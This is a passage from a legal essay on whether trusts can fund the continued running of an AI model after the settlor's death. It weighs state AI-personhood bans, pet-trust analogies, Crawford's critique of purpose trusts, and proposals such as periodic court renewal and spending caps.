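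An heir has a slightly stronger argument under Utah's law. The Utah Legislature (2024) defined legal personhood as the "legal rights and obligations" of an individual or another kind of person, and its ban applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law". The heir could argue that a court which orders a trustee to keep a model running is recognising the model's right to run. The trustee could answer that the order enforces a human's right against the trustee. Utah's ban also covers animals, and Liebman observes that it does not purport to repeal the state's pet trust law. If pet trusts survive, a trust that gives a model less than a pet trust gives an animal should survive too.

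The law could still affect how Utah courts describe pet trusts. If an animal holds equitable title, it has a legal right that the ban seems to forbid. A judge can avoid the conflict by treating the animal as the object of the trust. Laws like Utah's may therefore make Liebman's view of pet trusts harder to defend, and so weaken any argument from pets to models.

Liebman asks whether a judge in such a state could give a sentient robot a right to a power source but no right to own property. A purpose trust avoids the question, because the trustee can pay for the electricity whether or not the robot has rights. The personhood laws are a much greater obstacle to paragraph 14 of the sample clause, which passes the fund to the model if a court declares that the model can own property. A Utah court could not make that declaration while the ban is in force.

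The legislators' stated reasons also have little to do with trusts. Cody Maynard, who sponsored the Oklahoma bill, says in SAN's news report *States rush to deny AI personhood* that he wants to stop companies from shifting the blame for accidents onto their AI. A purpose trust leaves the blame with the trustee or the company that runs the model.

Some of the bills also declare what AI systems are like. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, as introduced, would bar them from personhood and also declare them nonsentient. Such a law could undermine a clause telling the trustee to stop "if the Model is suffering", because an Ohio judge might have to hold that the model cannot suffer. Paragraph 17 reduces this risk by making the experts' certificate the trigger, so a judge would only need to find that they had signed one.

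The Regulatory Review mainly criticizes these laws for having no way to correct them if the science changes. It suggests a ban could expire after ten years unless legislators renewed it, or a finding by a body such as the National Academies could trigger a review. Either would suit a long-lasting trust better than a permanent ban. So far, the courts have not offered a way around the existing laws. The Nonhuman Rights Project sued to overturn Utah's law, but Liebman reports that the trial court dismissed the case in May 2025 without deciding whether the law was valid.

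The model does not acquire legal status by belonging to a trust. *Upon Further Consideration* explains that American courts treat a trust as a relationship rather than a legal person, and that the trustee holds the legal title. *Should Trusts Be Legal Persons?* (Hofri-Winogradow, 2026) notes that the law still often treats trusts as persons for matters such as tax and standing. Even if a state made the trust a full legal person, the trust would own the model as a company owns a computer.

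### Crawford's case for limiting these trusts

Crawford's *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem* helps explain why enforcement gives the model so little. She argues that the beneficiary principle was a means of enforcement, not a general theory of human flourishing. It ensured that somebody with a legal claim could watch the trustee. She sees purpose trusts as a systematic response to real limitations in that principle. If the beneficiary's job was to watch the trustee, an enforcer can take over that job without the model or anyone else becoming a beneficiary.

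Appointing an enforcer addresses the concern in *Morice*, where the court wanted somebody in whose favour it could order performance. It addresses *Astor* less fully, because the judge there also worried about large private funds beyond public control.

Crawford calls trusts for AI companions a limiting case. An AI companion may have no interests at all, whereas a dog can suffer, and a frozen person was once alive and might conceivably be revived. A dog will also die within a few years, but an AI companion has no natural lifespan and costs money for as long as it runs. If a trust for an AI companion is valid, it is hard to think of a harmless private purpose for which a trust would be invalid.

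Crawford draws on feminist legal theory and on law and political economy, a school that studies how law distributes wealth and power. She objects that trust law has moved from protecting beneficiaries to carrying out the settlor's wishes. She argues that this shift displaces people who would otherwise hold rights, concentrates discretion in trustees, and raises concerns about distribution. In her companion article on Delaware, she argues that enforcement by proxies separates a trustee's power from accountability to beneficiaries.

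The point about accountability is the most persuasive. A grandchild who is a beneficiary has a strong reason to sue a trustee who wastes the money, because the grandchild becomes poorer. An enforcer loses nothing personally when a model goes offline, so the trust needs yearly tests, staggered terms and a separate protector to supply the oversight that a beneficiary would provide out of self-interest.

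Cronan objects to perpetual trusts partly because they promote inherited wealth within lines of descent. A trust for a model does not do this, because it takes money away from the settlor's descendants, and most of its spending goes to hosting companies and professionals. One such trust would hardly matter to anyone outside the family. But if 10,000 people each put $1.64 million into a trust for a small model, they would tie up $16.4 billion and might occupy 10,000 chips that other people could use.

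Crawford wants legislatures to reclassify and rename purpose trusts, impose stricter fiduciary duties and more oversight, and limit how long the trusts last and how much they can hold. Some of these proposals would affect a trust for a model much more than others.

More oversight would help almost any settlor. If filing a yearly report with a public official cost $2,000, the trust would need about $67,000 more, assuming a 3% real return. That is a modest price for having someone who would notice if the server stopped. Stricter duties would help less, because they are useful only if someone enforces them. A new name would cost almost nothing and might stop people from assuming that the model is a beneficiary.

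A fixed time limit of 21 years would defeat the trust's purpose, but a renewal requirement could have little effect on it. A legislature could require a court to renew the trust every 50 years, after checking that the files were intact and that somebody still had a use for them. If each hearing cost $50,000 in today's money, the settlor would need to set aside only about $15,000 at the start to pay for all of them.

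A cap on the size of the fund could prevent the trust from holding a large enough reserve. A $2 million limit would allow the basic fund for the small model, but not the $4.7 million needed to cut its risk of running out to about 5%. A cap on yearly spending would be better because it would limit how much electricity and hardware the trust could use, while letting the trustee keep a reserve for bad years.

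### The case for the settlor's freedom

While she is alive, the settlor can spend $49,200 a year on her model, or the whole $1.64 million on travel. Her adult children generally have no right to stop her, and in nearly every American state she can leave them nothing when she dies, so it seems strange to say they are losing something that was theirs. If the law lets her give the money to a stranger who will waste it, there should be a good reason for stopping her from paying for something harmless that she loves.

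Crawford's concern about displaced rights-holders is weakest here, because the trust takes no existing right from the children. Defenders of settlors can also point out that the settlor may live more happily for thirty years knowing that somebody will look after the model, and she can know this only if courts will enforce the trust.

Someone who pays to run a model while she is alive bears the cost herself and can cancel the server if a better model appears or the old one begins to bore her. After her death the trustee has to keep paying, and nobody can ask her whether she still thinks it worthwhile. Her freedom to spend her money as she likes is a strong reason to enforce the trust for the first few decades, while people who knew her may still use the model, but a much weaker reason to bind a trustee in the year 2300.

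Periodic renewal by a court is a better way to deal with a model nobody uses than an early end date or a low cap. A court that found no users could order the trustee to stop paying for inference and keep the files, which would free most of the resources without destroying anything. The statute should also prevent the settlor's heirs from collecting the money when a court refuses renewal. Otherwise, they would have a chance to profit at every hearing by showing that nobody cares about the model.
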